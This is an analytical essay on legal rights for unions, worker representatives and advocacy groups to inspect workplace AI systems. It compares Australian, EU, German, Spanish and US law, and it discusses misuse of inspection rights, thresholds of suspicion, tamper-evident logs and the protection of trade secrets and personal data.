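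A strategy does not give anyone the right to inspect a scheduling program. But if the model laws eventually deal with the same matters as the New South Wales Act, the state's minister must review the Act against them. That review could lead the state to weaken its inspection power for consistency, or lead the other states to adopt the same power.

The federal government is planning separate legislation on AI. On 10 November the prime minister announced mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them. The ACTU's *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation* supported the announcement. Sugue's *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (2026) reports that ACTU secretary Melissa Donnelly had told a parliamentary inquiry that workers faced intrusive monitoring and opaque decisions with little meaningful consultation.

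The inquiry's final report contains more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that one is for the government to encourage employers and workers to consult earlier, before AI tools go live. Encouragement would not require employers to disclose anything. The new regulator would also examine AI tools, but would face the usual problem of reaching enough workplaces.

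### Information and explanations under the EU's AI Act

The European Union has no general equivalent of the New South Wales power. Most of the duties in its 2024 AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, dismissal, monitoring performance, and allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. A program that assigned shifts purely by availability might not count as high-risk.

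Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives that a high-risk system will be used on them before using it at work. The article does not require the employer to disclose settings, share logs or wait for anyone's agreement. The notice is mainly useful because people who know about a system can start asking about it, which job applicants in New York often could not do.

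Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. A worker might learn that software marked her down for slow scanning, and could then show that her scanner was broken. She would not learn whether the software marked down older colleagues more often, unless many of them asked for explanations and somebody compared the answers.

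Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national supervisory authority under Article 85. The authority must take complaints into account, but the article does not guarantee an investigation. Authorities can demand documents and, in some circumstances, a developer's source code. A complaint can therefore lead to a more extensive inspection than any union's, but the complainant cannot conduct it and has no right under Article 85 to attend.

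The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems used in employment, credit and public benefits to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include the one in Article 26(7). Articles 85 and 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but Article 86's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems. Because the amendment also postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, Article 86 will probably be of little practical use before December 2027.

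### Delivery riders and other platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives much greater rights to people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

A platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data the systems use, and how much weight the main factors carry. Workers' representatives are entitled to this information in detail before the platform introduces a system, before it makes changes that affect working conditions, and whenever they ask. Advance notice is useful because the platform can change its software overnight.

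Workers can also ask for an explanation of a decision and for a human to review it, and the platform has two weeks to answer a request for review. It must give written reasons if it suspends an account or refuses to pay. At least every two years, it must evaluate how its automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, and involve the workers' representatives. These evaluations are better suited to finding discrimination than individual explanations are, because they can compare groups, but the platform still chooses and analyses the data.

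When consulting a platform about these systems, representatives may bring an expert of their choice if they need one. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, provided they are proportionate. The directive also requires platforms to give workers a private channel for contacting one another and their representatives, which may be as important as the information for riders who rarely meet.

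The directive lets the expert question what the platform says about its system, but it gives no right to inspect the system itself. Once there is a case, a court can order the platform to disclose evidence.

### Works councils and their experts

In Germany, a firm's employees can elect a works council, which has legal rights to information and consultation. The employer must tell the council about working methods that use AI at the planning stage and give it the documents it needs for its work. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. On other subjects, the council may have to prove that it needs outside help, which can delay the advice until after the decision. The employer pays for the expert, but the two sides must still agree on who the expert is and what the advice will cost.

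The council also has leverage because an employer cannot introduce technology that monitors workers' behaviour or performance unless the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides the matter. A council that does not understand how a system scores people can refuse to agree until the employer explains it. Employers may then provide demonstrations and test results that no law specifically requires.

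That leverage depends on whether the employer can monitor staff. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts in their browsers, because the employer could not see what they did there. Many German workers, particularly in small firms, have no works council.

Spain gives worker representatives a right to information about AI systems but no special right to an expert. Since 2021 companies have had to tell works councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions about working conditions, hiring or keeping a job. The duty came from a law about delivery riders but applies in every industry. A council should therefore learn, for example, that a system sets a target of 120 items an hour or lowers a worker's score for refusing a shift. The duty does not clearly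 extend to logs, so a council would have difficulty finding out whether the rules affect one group more than another.

French works councils can call in an expert when an employer introduces new technology, and courts have been willing to make employers wait while this happens. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, suspended a company's use of new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council. The company had described the early use as a pilot.

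The European Commission may propose broader rules for AI at work. In December 2025, it began consulting unions and employers about a Quality Jobs Act, including how employers use algorithms to manage workers. It scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to approve any proposal, so it gives workers no rights for now.

Evidence on whether consultation makes workplace AI better is limited. In 2022 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed about 5,300 workers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. Those whose employers consulted workers about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. But employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, and the survey did not count faults that consultation uncovered.

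### What American unions can ask for

The United States has no federal law on workers' access to AI, but its general labour law entitles certified unions to information they need to bargain or handle grievances. A union could use this right to ask how software sets a quota or which data led to a dismissal. The union must show that the information is relevant but doesn't have to show that the employer has broken a law, so the right is easier to invoke than the one in New South Wales.

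The 1979 Supreme Court case *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* resembles a dispute over a scoring algorithm. Workers had failed an aptitude test for a better job, and their union wanted the questions, the answer sheets and the scores. The company offered to show the test to a psychologist the union chose, but not to the union. The court held that the labour board could not force the company to hand the test directly to the union. Employers could cite the case to withhold a model from union officials, but it also supports letting an independent expert examine the model for them.

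Unions can sometimes enter a workplace to inspect it. In *Holyoke Water Power* (1985), a union wanted its own industrial hygienist to measure noise at a power plant. The labour board weighed the employer's property rights against the workers' need for proper representation and ordered the company to let the hygienist in, and a federal appeals court upheld the order. The same reasoning might require an employer to give a union access to a scheduling program if documents could not answer the union's question. Employers would probably object that inspecting a program, unlike measuring noise, could expose trade secrets.

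Contracts can add rights that the law does not provide. The 2023 agreement between Hollywood studios and the Writers Guild of America requires studios that give writers AI-generated material to tell them so. The value of this right to be informed depends on the studio's honesty. A union that wanted to inspect AI systems would have to bargain for access to settings or logs, a named expert, and a way to resolve disputes over refused access, and would probably have to give up something in return. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union.

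Some states give warehouse workers a right to data whether or not they have a union. Under a New York law in force since 2023, employees of large warehouse operators can ask for a description of their quotas, their own work-speed records, and combined figures for similar employees at the same site. The combined figures let a worker see whether a target is out of reach for everyone or just for her. They are less useful for finding discrimination, because they do not separate older workers from younger ones.

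| Law | Being informed | Explanation | Expert | Inspection | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Act | No general duty to announce AI | Possibly, as "reasonable assistance" | No express right | Yes, with a suspected breach | Awaiting guidelines at last report |
| EU AI Act | Workers and representatives, before use | For some harmful decisions | No | By authorities only | Main duties at work start in December 2027 |
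| EU Platform Work Directive | In detail, including planned changes | Yes, with human review | Yes; larger platforms pay | No | Deadline for national laws has just passed |
| German works council law | At the planning stage | Through the council | Yes; employer pays | Documents rather than the system | In force |
| Spanish law | Parameters, rules and instructions | General rules, not individual decisions | No special right | No | In force |
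| US labour law | When a union asks for relevant information | If relevant to bargaining or a grievance | Sometimes | Premises, in some cases | In force |

European representatives can often learn more about a system before the employer introduces it, while a New South Wales official may be able to check what it does afterwards. The two kinds of right would work better together, because an official who already had the employer's written description could check it against the settings and logs instead of using the visit to find out what software the business used.

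### People without a union

Almost none of these laws cover patients, benefit claimants, borrowers or chatbot users. They mostly have a right to information about themselves instead. An American lender that refuses an application must give the main reasons. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, or substantially help to make, using personal information. A borrower may learn from such a policy that software was involved, but not why her application was refused.

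European data protection law goes further for decisions that software makes alone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's highest court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. This is a better right than the Idaho claimants had when their state called its formula a trade secret, but the explanation covers only one person's case.

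Somebody therefore has to hold the right for the group. One possibility is a nonprofit that people authorise, as British drivers authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data. European law lets people appoint a nonprofit to complain or sue over their personal data. Approved consumer organisations can also sue companies on behalf of consumers in general, and lawmakers extended this to breaches of the AI Act. For chatbot users, such an organisation would be a natural holder of an inspection right. It could already test the public product, so the useful addition would be access to what only the company has, such as records of complaints or how often a known error reached users. At present it can ask a court for such evidence only as part of a lawsuit. (Outside researchers have a separate route to some platform data.)

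In 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil liberties groups had sued together with a trade union federation and the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, a national council that represents benefit claimants. The government did not disclose the system's risk model or indicators, and the court ruled against the state partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to verify. The plaintiffs won without seeing the model, so the case did not establish whether it flagged the wrong people, which a right to inspect it might have revealed.

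Authorisation does not work well for people who cannot easily give it, such as many participants in Idaho's disability programme. Each US state already has a protection and advocacy agency for people with disabilities, which could act for them. Congress created this system in 1975 after reports of terrible conditions at Willowbrook, a New York institution. By law, the agencies must be independent of service providers. When they suspect abuse or neglect, they can enter institutions, speak to residents privately and read records, in some cases without consent if the person is unable to give it.

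These powers resemble an Australian permit holder's and also require a suspicion or a complaint, but an agency represents people who never voted for it or joined it. The powers cover institutions and individual records, so an agency would probably struggle to use them to demand the error rates of a budget formula. A legislature could give the agencies that power without creating a new body. They already know the programmes, and their clients include people whose benefits depend on such formulas.

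England has tried a milder arrangement for patients, in which trained volunteers from local Healthwatch bodies can enter hospitals and care homes to observe the service but have no special access to software or medical records. In 2025 the government announced plans to abolish these bodies. A government that runs or pays for a service can also close the public body that inspects it on patients' behalf. Members' fees protect a union from this, but few benefit claimants could afford to fund an organisation themselves.

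Rejected borrowers may be the hardest group to represent, because even a consumer organisation has no way of knowing who they are. It could still have a right to see anonymous totals of approvals, refusals and later defaults for different groups. A borrower who suspected discrimination could then go to the organisation, which could check the suspicion against thousands of other decisions.

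## Preventing misuse of inspection rights

An organisation that inspects on a group's behalf may have aims of its own. Union officials might use safety inspections to recruit members or gain leverage in a pay dispute, or inspect so often and on such weak grounds that the visits become a burden. The party being inspected can also cheat, by obstructing a lawful visit. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from Australia, where governments have repeatedly investigated the main construction union, the CFMEU.

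### What inquiries found in Australian construction

The federal Royal Commission into Trade Union Governance and Corruption heard from 505 witnesses over 21 months, according to The Canberra Times' *Trade unions royal commission refers Canberra officials for investigation*. The commission's *Final Report* (2015) used case studies and described widespread misconduct in every part of Australia except the Northern Territory. SBS's *CFMEU slams safety recommendations* reported that the commission found that CFMEU officials sometimes ignored the rules on entry, and that it recommended changing those rules. Dave Noonan, who led the union's construction division, objected that the commission had never asked him, ordinary members or developers how they worked together on safety.

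Noonan had an obvious interest in discrediting the findings, but he had a point. Case studies can prove that some officials abuse entry rights, but not how often, because nobody holds public hearings about routine visits, such as one where an official finds a loose handrail and the employer fixes it.

Queensland opened its own inquiry into the union and began public hearings in October 2025. The commissioner, Stuart Wood, published interim findings in November 2026 after hearing what he called "highly disturbing evidence of misconduct", according to The Queenslander's *CFMEU probe findings delivered early amid ‘urgent’ need* (2026). The findings mainly concern the cost of government building projects and include no estimate of how often officials misuse entry rights. They led the state to announce a new industry code and a body to enforce it, according to The Queenslander's *‘Line in sand’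 for construction industry after probe* (2026). Wood's final report is due in December 2027.

Until then, the most detailed evidence is what witnesses have told the inquiry. The *Statement of Sarina Wise*, who has run field operations at the state's labour inspectorate since October 2023, describes numerous requests in early 2024 for inspectors to help CFMEU officials whom employers had refused to admit. Inspectors often found that the officials had refused to sign the visitor register. On many of these occasions, union members stopped work when the inspectors arrived, and the inspectors had no power to order them back to work.

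In the CFMEU Inquiry's *Transcript Day 2 Public Hearings* (2026), another inspector described being sent to disputes over entry and finding no dispute and nobody from the union there. She also said that after she and a colleague decided not to issue a notice the union wanted, the inspectorate sent somebody else, who issued it. The Queenslander's *Union demanded barbecues every Friday for workers* (2026) reported evidence from a site manager on a Brisbane rail project that shallow puddles had stopped work. Puddles can be a pretext for stopping work, but they are a real danger if a power cable runs through them.

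Witnesses disagree about the size of the burden on the inspectorate. Wise recorded as many as ten contacts between the union and one regional director in a day, and in August 2024 she proposed sending all union requests through a central phone line. Her acting superior shelved the idea in September, writing that the number of calls was reportedly very low. But a former department head conceded at the inquiry that officials had paused the phone line after incessant union demands, according to The Queenslander's *Former premier apologises after scathing union findings* (2026).

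The inspectorate adopted the central line that November, and Wise says the union's requests then fell significantly. She gives no figures, and the line may not have caused the fall, because an outside administrator had taken control of the union in August. The inspectorate's reactive visits, which include those unions request, had already fallen from 1,398 in July to 1,057 in September, according to Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 964* (2025).

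### How often officials misuse their powers

A report to the Queensland inquiry by the barrister Geoffrey Watson documents more than 2,600 breaches of industrial law by one union, the CFMEU, and more than A$28 million in fines, according to The Urban Developer's *Corruption and Fear Stalked Setka-Era CFMEU*. Industrial law covers far more than entry to workplaces, so these totals do not show how many of the union's workplace visits were improper.

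Calculating a rate of misuse also requires the number of proper visits, which nobody publishes. AREEA, an employers' association, reports that officials and their unions made 1,355 applications for entry permits in 2017–18, but a permit holder might make one visit a year or several a week. Queensland Unions (2024), a union federation, said that hundreds of representatives entered workplaces in the state every day without trouble. If that meant 200 visits each working day, there would be about 50,000 a year. Even if only 1% of them involved misuse, there would be 500 incidents a year, or roughly ten a week, which could keep inspectors busy and fill an inquiry's hearings.

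Queensland's coal mines have better records. The Queensland Resources Council, which represents mining companies, accused the mining union's three industry representatives of abusing their power to close mines. The council wanted them to ask a government inspector to decide instead, according to OHS Career's *CFMEU threatens to close Queensland mines on safety proposal*. Mining Weekly's *Warning for Qld mine safety changes* reported that when the government proposed weakening the representatives' powers, the union blamed lobbying by companies ideologically opposed to them.

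Walters and colleagues found little sign of abuse in the mine inspection reports they read. Industry representatives suspended work in 24 cases, or 5% of their reports, compared with 2% for government inspectors. In all but one of the 24 orders, representatives cited a hazard that could kill, and only about six orders closed a whole mine. Representatives issued other formal notices in 8% of their reports, compared with 24% for inspectors. Managers referred a few of the representatives' notices to inspectors, and the researchers found no evidence that inspectors judged any of them improper.

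Representatives told the researchers that they deliberately kept safety separate from pay and other industrial matters, which they left to union colleagues. One warned that a representative who mixed the two would probably face prosecution. Queensland's mining law forbids representatives from using their powers for anything except safety and health, and from impeding production unnecessarily.

The union paid for this study, and representatives wrote the reports themselves. A representative who closed a mine to win a pay dispute would be unlikely to record that as the reason. The study therefore makes routine abuse unlikely but does not rule out individual cases. At the time, the representatives belonged to a division of the same national union as the construction officials, so the union's reputation in one industry was a poor guide to its conduct in another. Caruana's *Pike report draws attention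 to Qld safety roles* reports that a New Zealand inquiry into the Pike River mine disaster had recommended Queensland's model before the study appeared.

### Obstruction by employers

Employers have also broken the rules on entry. *Entry permits/entry rights*, a listing of Australian workplace news, reports that a court fined two related training companies A$30,000 for blocking officials who wanted to talk to apprentices. Another employer had to pay more than A$42,000 for preventing an official from holding talks in a lunchroom. Both cases concerned the right to meet workers, which is separate from the right to inspect for safety. They cannot show how common obstruction is, because officials may never sue the employers who turn them away.

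When a builder and an official disagree over entry to a site, it is not always clear who is obstructing whom. The builder has good reason to want a list of everyone on site in case of fire, so an official who refuses to sign in looks unreasonable. But the builder could also add conditions to the sign-in form that no official would accept. Legislators could prevent many of these disputes by specifying what an official must sign.

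Obstruction would be easier to disguise when the inspection involves software. An employer could admit the official, demonstrate the scheduling program with unusually lenient settings, and then hand over thousands of records without shift numbers. Drivers who requested their data from Uber received files almost as hard to use, whether or not the company intended it. A rule that set the format of the records in advance would give officials a definite standard to enforce.

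### Entry permits and the Powell case

Australia's national industrial tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, issues federal entry permits to union officials whom it considers "fit and proper". It must consider whether the official has had appropriate training, has broken industrial law, or has convictions for offences involving dishonesty, violence or entry to premises. It must also consider any earlier suspension of a permit. It cannot issue a permit while a suspension under state law is in force.

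The test does not exclude everyone with a bad record. In June 2025 the tribunal gave a permit to an official with a 2014 conviction for armed robbery, who had served a prison sentence and completed rehabilitation, according to Fair Work Mate's *[2025] FWC 1486* (2025). Fair Work Mate's *[2026] FWC 2614* (2026) describes another official who lost his permit in 2021, regained it with conditions in 2023 and received a new one in 2026. Figures on how many applicants the tribunal refuses are not readily available, so it is hard to say how much misuse the test prevents. Its main value may be in deterring misuse by officials who don't want to lose their permits.

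The Federal Court of Australia considered who needs a permit in *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Powell* (2017). In 2014 the elected safety representative at a building site in Ringwood, Victoria, asked Michael Powell, a CFMEU official, to help with safety problems there. Powell came four times. He had no federal permit and said he did not need one, because state law let a safety representative seek help from "any person" and required the employer to admit that person.

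The police twice refused to remove Powell. On another visit, a government inspector said the representative was entitled to Powell's help, but the police later removed Powell and charged him with refusing to leave. They eventually withdrew the charges. The federal building regulator then sued him for entering without a permit. The first judge found for Powell, reasoning that state law gave the right to the safety representative, not the helper.

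Three appeal judges disagreed. They held that Powell was using a right to enter because the employer had to admit him. Under federal law, a union official may not use such a right without a permit. The judges saw "no reason of policy or commonsense" to require a permit from an official who suspects a breach but not from one whom a representative has invited, and they thought this distinction would cause confusion on building sites. Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal, according to MinterEllison's *High Court views on permits for right of entry for safety*. Powell received a penalty of A$2,600 in 2019, according to Fair Work Mate's *Australian Building and Construction Commissioner v Powell (No 2)* (2019).

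Nothing in the agreed facts suggests that Powell had any purpose except safety, so the case shows that a permit rule can exclude people who are not abusing the right. WorkSafe Victoria, the state's labour inspectorate, was disappointed by the decision and believed it would have a serious impact, according to Safety Solutions' *Victorian OHS court ruling* (2017). Safety representatives can still call a union official who holds a permit, so they lose most where few officials have one or where the best-qualified person does not.

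The rule also applies only to union officials. An independent engineer could have made the same four visits without a permit, if the employer accepted that the engineer knew enough about safety. If a law on AI inspections copied this rule, a data analyst on a union's staff might need a permit while a freelance analyst doing the same work would not. Legislators could avoid this by requiring whoever leads the inspection to hold a permit and take responsibility for any experts who help.

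A permit system also has to cover people who do not claim a right. *Right of entry*, another listing of workplace news, reports that one court found two CFMEU officials had not broken the entry rules when they ignored requests to show their permits, because they were not trying to use their legal rights. A higher court overturned that finding.

### Training

Training should reduce honest mistakes more than deliberate abuse. Queensland's coal-mine representatives must be experienced miners with qualifications in risk management, safety investigations and communication. Full-time industry representatives also need a higher mining qualification. These requirements may help explain why inspectors found so little fault with the representatives' notices.

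Ordinary safety representatives in Australia must also complete a course before they can order an employer to fix something, yet inspectors cancel many of these orders. A short course may not be enough without experienced colleagues to consult. Representatives would find fewer problems if longer training discouraged volunteers, particularly in groups such as benefit claimants, who have no employer to pay for the training. One alternative is to train a few specialists thoroughly and let less experienced representatives phone them for advice, as the mines do.

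### Requiring a reasonable suspicion

Requiring Australian officials to have a reasonable suspicion before they enter reduces the number of visits and can make each finding more reliable. This is because the share of findings that are correct depends heavily on how many of the inspected systems are faulty.

Suppose that 5% of AI systems have a serious fault. An inspection flags 80% of the faulty systems, but also wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The share of flags that are right is

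0.8*p* ÷ [0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the share of inspected systems that are faulty. With *p* at 0.05, this is 0.04 ÷ 0.135, or about 30%, so most of the employers that inspectors flag have done nothing wrong. If officials inspect only where they have a reasonable suspicion, and 25% of those systems are faulty, the share rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.275, or about 73%. Better tests would help less. Halving the rate of false alarms to 5%, with no requirement of suspicion, would raise the share only from 30% to 46%.

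If people can inspect only systems they suspect are faulty, some faulty systems will go uninspected because they never arouse suspicion. Suppose 50 of 1,000 systems are faulty, and people suspect 100 systems, of which 25 are faulty. The other 25 faulty systems would not be inspected.

| | Inspect all 1,000 | Inspect 100 at random | Inspect the 100 under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty systems found | 40 | 4 | 20 |
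| False alarms | 95 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 30% | 73% |
| Faulty systems missed | 10 | 46 | 30 |

An organisation that can carry out only 100 inspections finds five times as many faults by inspecting only systems under suspicion as by choosing systems at random. But half of the faulty systems are not under suspicion, so its inspectors can never find them. These are likely to include the systems whose harm is hardest to notice, such as one that gives a particular group slightly lower credit scores than it should. A regulator could find some of them by inspecting systems without waiting for a suspicion.

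The benefit also disappears if officials invent their suspicions, because their targets would then be no more likely than average to have a fault. Only about 30% of their flags would be right. A regulator might notice this if it recorded how often experts confirmed each organisation's findings, but it would need dozens of cases to distinguish invented suspicions from sincere ones that turned out to be wrong.

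Courts decide how much evidence a suspicion requires. *Right of entry* reports that the Federal Court upheld a refusal by the airline Qantas to hand over documents about a scheme for using up aircraft engineers' leave. A union leader said the decision made it harder to enter workplaces to prove breaches. If courts demand too much evidence, people have to see the records to gain the right to see them, which would be a particular problem with software. Under a reasonable threshold for AI, a pattern in a few workers' schedules might be enough to justify an inspection, even if the numbers were too small to prove anything.

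### Limits on what officials may ask for

The law can also limit an inspection to material that bears on the suspected breach. An official who suspects an excessive work rate could then see the pace settings and logs but not the company's wage negotiations. This limit makes safety visits less useful in a pay dispute, but it can also hide faults, because the cause of an excessive pace may lie in a part of the system that nobody thought to mention.

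People could also misuse inspection rights by making too many requests. An earlier Queensland government had passed a law that would let permit holders and safety representatives ask the inspectorate for its records of enforcement against employers. In October 2025 the new government introduced a bill to counter it, arguing that the law set no limit on the number of requests and that the CFMEU could exploit this (Queensland Government, 2025). The worry is reasonable, but such records help people see whether an employer has repeatedly broken the rules. Legislators could keep the right and cap the number of requests, with exceptions for serious new evidence.

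A cap on AI inspections should apply to each system, not just each visit. Otherwise a union with members at 50 warehouses could ask the same supplier the same questions 50 times. One joint inspection would cost everyone less and probably find more.

### Notice when software can change in minutes

Australian union officials have a separate federal right to enter workplaces and talk to employees, including potential members. They must give between 24 hours' and 14 days' notice of these visits unless they have an exemption certificate, according to Live Performance Australia's *Right of Entry Fact Sheet* (2024). Where the law allows safety visits without notice, an official who wants to recruit has a reason to claim a safety concern.

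Queensland removed most of that incentive in 2024 by also requiring 24 hours' notice for safety investigations. Deputy Premier Bleijie (2024) announced the change in *A Fresh Start for Queensland* and said it brought the rules into line with federal law. He also said it would stop the CFMEU from using safety as an industrial weapon, Daily Cargo News reported. The union replied in *Queensland Workers Rally for Right of Entry* that the government was reviving a failed policy that would delay investigations.

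The rule exempts immediate or imminent hazards, and in *New notice required in QLD*, MinterEllison expected disputes about which breaches qualify. An unguarded blade clearly qualifies, but a work rate that will injure people's backs over several months probably does not, so the exception would not cover much of the harm that scheduling software causes.

Advance notice hinders detection more when the employer can easily hide the problem. A builder with a day's warning can clear a blocked fire exit but cannot replace a tunnel's ventilation. Warnings can also prevent harm. In November 2023, Wise's inspectorate wrote to more than 20,000 construction businesses before a series of inspections, some of them unannounced. A CFMEU official complained that this told businesses the inspectors were coming. Wise answered that inspectors could never visit 20,000 sites, and that firms they did not reach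 might fix their hazards anyway.

This argument is weaker for software, because an employer who lowers a pace target before a visit can easily restore it afterwards. Notice would therefore make harm harder to detect without preventing much of it, unless the employer also had to keep records of the versions used before the notice arrived.

A duty to preserve records would have to apply all the time. If it began only with the notice, an employer that routinely deleted its logs after 90 days could lawfully have no logs left relating to a complaint from six months earlier.

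Employers could also prove that they had not rewritten the records. Every evening, a program would calculate a hash, a short code that changes completely if anybody alters the data behind it. Each day's code would be

*h*ₜ = H(*h*ₜ₋₁, *r*ₜ)

where H is the method of calculation, *r*ₜ is that day's records and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous day's code. The employer would send only the code to the regulator, which could not work out the records from it. An inspector who later received the records could recalculate the codes. If the employer had changed an entry from March, the codes would stop matching from that day onwards.

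This method cannot show that a record was accurate when it was made. An employer could log an easier target while the scanners displayed a harder one, or leave some decisions out. Workers' own schedules, photographs of their screens and occasional unannounced visits could reveal this. The law should also presume against an employer whose records have unexplained gaps, because otherwise the employer might lose less by deleting a log than by disclosing it.

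With these safeguards, giving notice would do little harm to an inspection of past decisions, and it would give the employer time to find someone who could explain the system. An unannounced visit is still better for checking what people do with the software, such as whether supervisors really override impossible schedules. New South Wales law may allow inspections both with and without notice, if SafeWork NSW is right that the older power to enter without notice still covers software.

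### Review of representatives' notices

According to Comcare, Australia's federal workplace safety regulator, a government inspector who reviews a safety representative's improvement notice considers whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that the employer is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again, and what should be done about it. If the inspector confirms the notice, it has the same force as a notice that an inspector issues, according to the statute on AustLII.

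Inspectors in Queensland cancel most contested notices. Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 975* (2025) reports that employers asked for reviews of eight notices between November 2024 and June 2025, and inspectors confirmed one and cancelled seven. In one case from February 2024, an inspector reviewed 47 notices by four representatives, confirmed one with changes and cancelled the other 46.

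These figures do not show that nearly all notices are baseless, because employers presumably contest the weakest ones and comply with many of the rest. Eight cases are also too few for a reliable rate, since the true share upheld could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 53%. The 47 notices came from a single dispute, so they are weak evidence about other workplaces. The answer came from Bleijie, who had campaigned to curb union powers, but the counts are easy to check.

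According to the same answer, representatives' notices often fail because of drafting errors or because the representative has misunderstood the law. A notice must identify the provision the employer is breaking and explain how. A representative can be right that a machine is dangerous but cite the wrong section, and if inspectors cancel the notice without looking at the machine, they miss the danger. It would be better to let representatives describe the danger and leave inspectors to find the relevant law, especially for AI, where the legal standards are still vague.

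Review can greatly reduce false alarms when it examines the facts. In the earlier example without a suspicion requirement, inspections produced 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. Suppose a second examiner, equally accurate and making independent mistakes, checks all 135. That examiner would confirm about 32 correct flags and 9.5 false ones, raising the share that are correct from 30% to 77%, but would also wrongly dismiss eight real faults.

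Reviews can also take a long time. A safety representative at a New South Wales government agency issued a notice in November 2017, and the state inspectorate cancelled it in 2018 for technical reasons. The representative appealed to the state's industrial tribunal. In March 2019 the tribunal adjourned the case until May, when it would decide whether it had jurisdiction, according to PSA's *Work Health & Safety Provisional Improvement Notice* (2019). By then the notice would be 18 months old, and many versions of a scheduling program are replaced sooner than that.

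### Tribunals, suspensions and fines

Disputes over entry need to be resolved faster than most tribunals can manage. In its *Letter to Deputy Premier* (2024), the builders' association Master Builders Queensland said that police did not come to resolve entry disputes because of an agreement between them and the state's industrial relations office. It asked for well-resourced, independent and unbiased inspectors who could intervene quickly. Independence matters to both sides. Employers will not trust the decisions of an inspectorate that replaces an inspector who refuses to issue a notice, as one witness alleged happened in Queensland, and an inspectorate that always sided with employers would be no better for workers.

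Tribunals are more useful for recurring disputes. In 2023 a union official filmed Queensland's safety inspectors at work, and the edited footage attracted abuse and more than 250,000 views online. In October the inspectors' own safety representatives directed their colleagues to stop visiting workplaces where this was likely to happen. A month later, the state's industrial tribunal helped the two sides agree on protections. The inspectors had used a worker's power to stop unsafe work in response to a union official's conduct, which shows that people may use such powers in unexpected ways.

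Fines can fail to deter misuse. Powell's A$2,600 penalty came five years after his visits. Watson's totals imply an average fine of about A$10,800 per breach, which was evidently not enough to stop a union that committed more than 2,600 breaches. A large employer could likewise keep obstructing inspections despite being fined.

Suspending a permit is a stronger sanction because it stops the official from entering work sites. It also leaves workers at those sites without an inspector, so the union should be able to send a replacement unless it organised the misconduct itself. An employer that repeatedly obstructs inspections faces no equivalent sanction, since regulators cannot easily suspend a warehouse's operations. They could, however, let officials visit that employer without notice for a year, or forbid it to use the disputed software until it opened the records.

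## Protecting trade secrets and personal data during an inspection

An inspection of an AI system can expose a firm's commercial secrets, other people's personal data, and details that would help someone attack or cheat the system. The size of each risk depends mainly on what the inspector opens. Suspending an inspector's permit prevents further visits, but it cannot recover a file the inspector has already copied.

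### What an inspection could expose

The developer usually holds the most valuable commercial secrets. A rival with the source code could copy a program's design, and one with the weights could run the model without paying to train it. The deployer's settings are worth less to a competitor, though a retailer might not want others to know how few staff it schedules for each sale. Even black-box access carries some risk, since a rival that collects enough of a model's answers can train a cheaper imitation on them.

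Personal data is mainly a problem with logs, saved chats and training data. A scheduling log, for example, may show who was ill and whom managers warned. Deleting the names may not hide who these people are, because if only one person at a depot works four-hour shifts on Sundays, her colleagues will recognise her.

Attackers would gain most from source code, weights and the results of safety tests, which may describe how to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. A benefits agency could also reasonably argue that people would evade a fraud check if they knew what triggered it, but this argument is weak for much workplace software. An employer whose software flags breaks longer than six minutes wants workers to take shorter breaks, and a worker who learns the limit will probably do so.

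Copies can also be stolen from the inspector. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit on public models. It said that in May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A claimants' group with two staff and 50,000 people's benefit records would be an easier target, which is a good reason to let such groups analyse records without taking copies.

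### Binding the inspector to secrecy

The simplest safeguard is to show inspectors the material and punish them if they reveal it. Members of a German works council, for example, may not disclose or exploit a trade secret they learned through the council if the employer has expressly told them to keep it secret. The duty continues after they leave and binds the council's experts too. Breaking it can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison, though prosecutors act only if the injured party asks. Members may discuss the secret with one another, so the whole council can decide what to do about a faulty system.

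An employer cannot silence the works council merely by calling something secret. In 2015 a labour court in Schleswig-Holstein held that planned job cuts were not automatically a trade secret. But a council that discloses a real secret by mistake risks prosecution, so a cautious council might say nothing even when it could lawfully warn staff.

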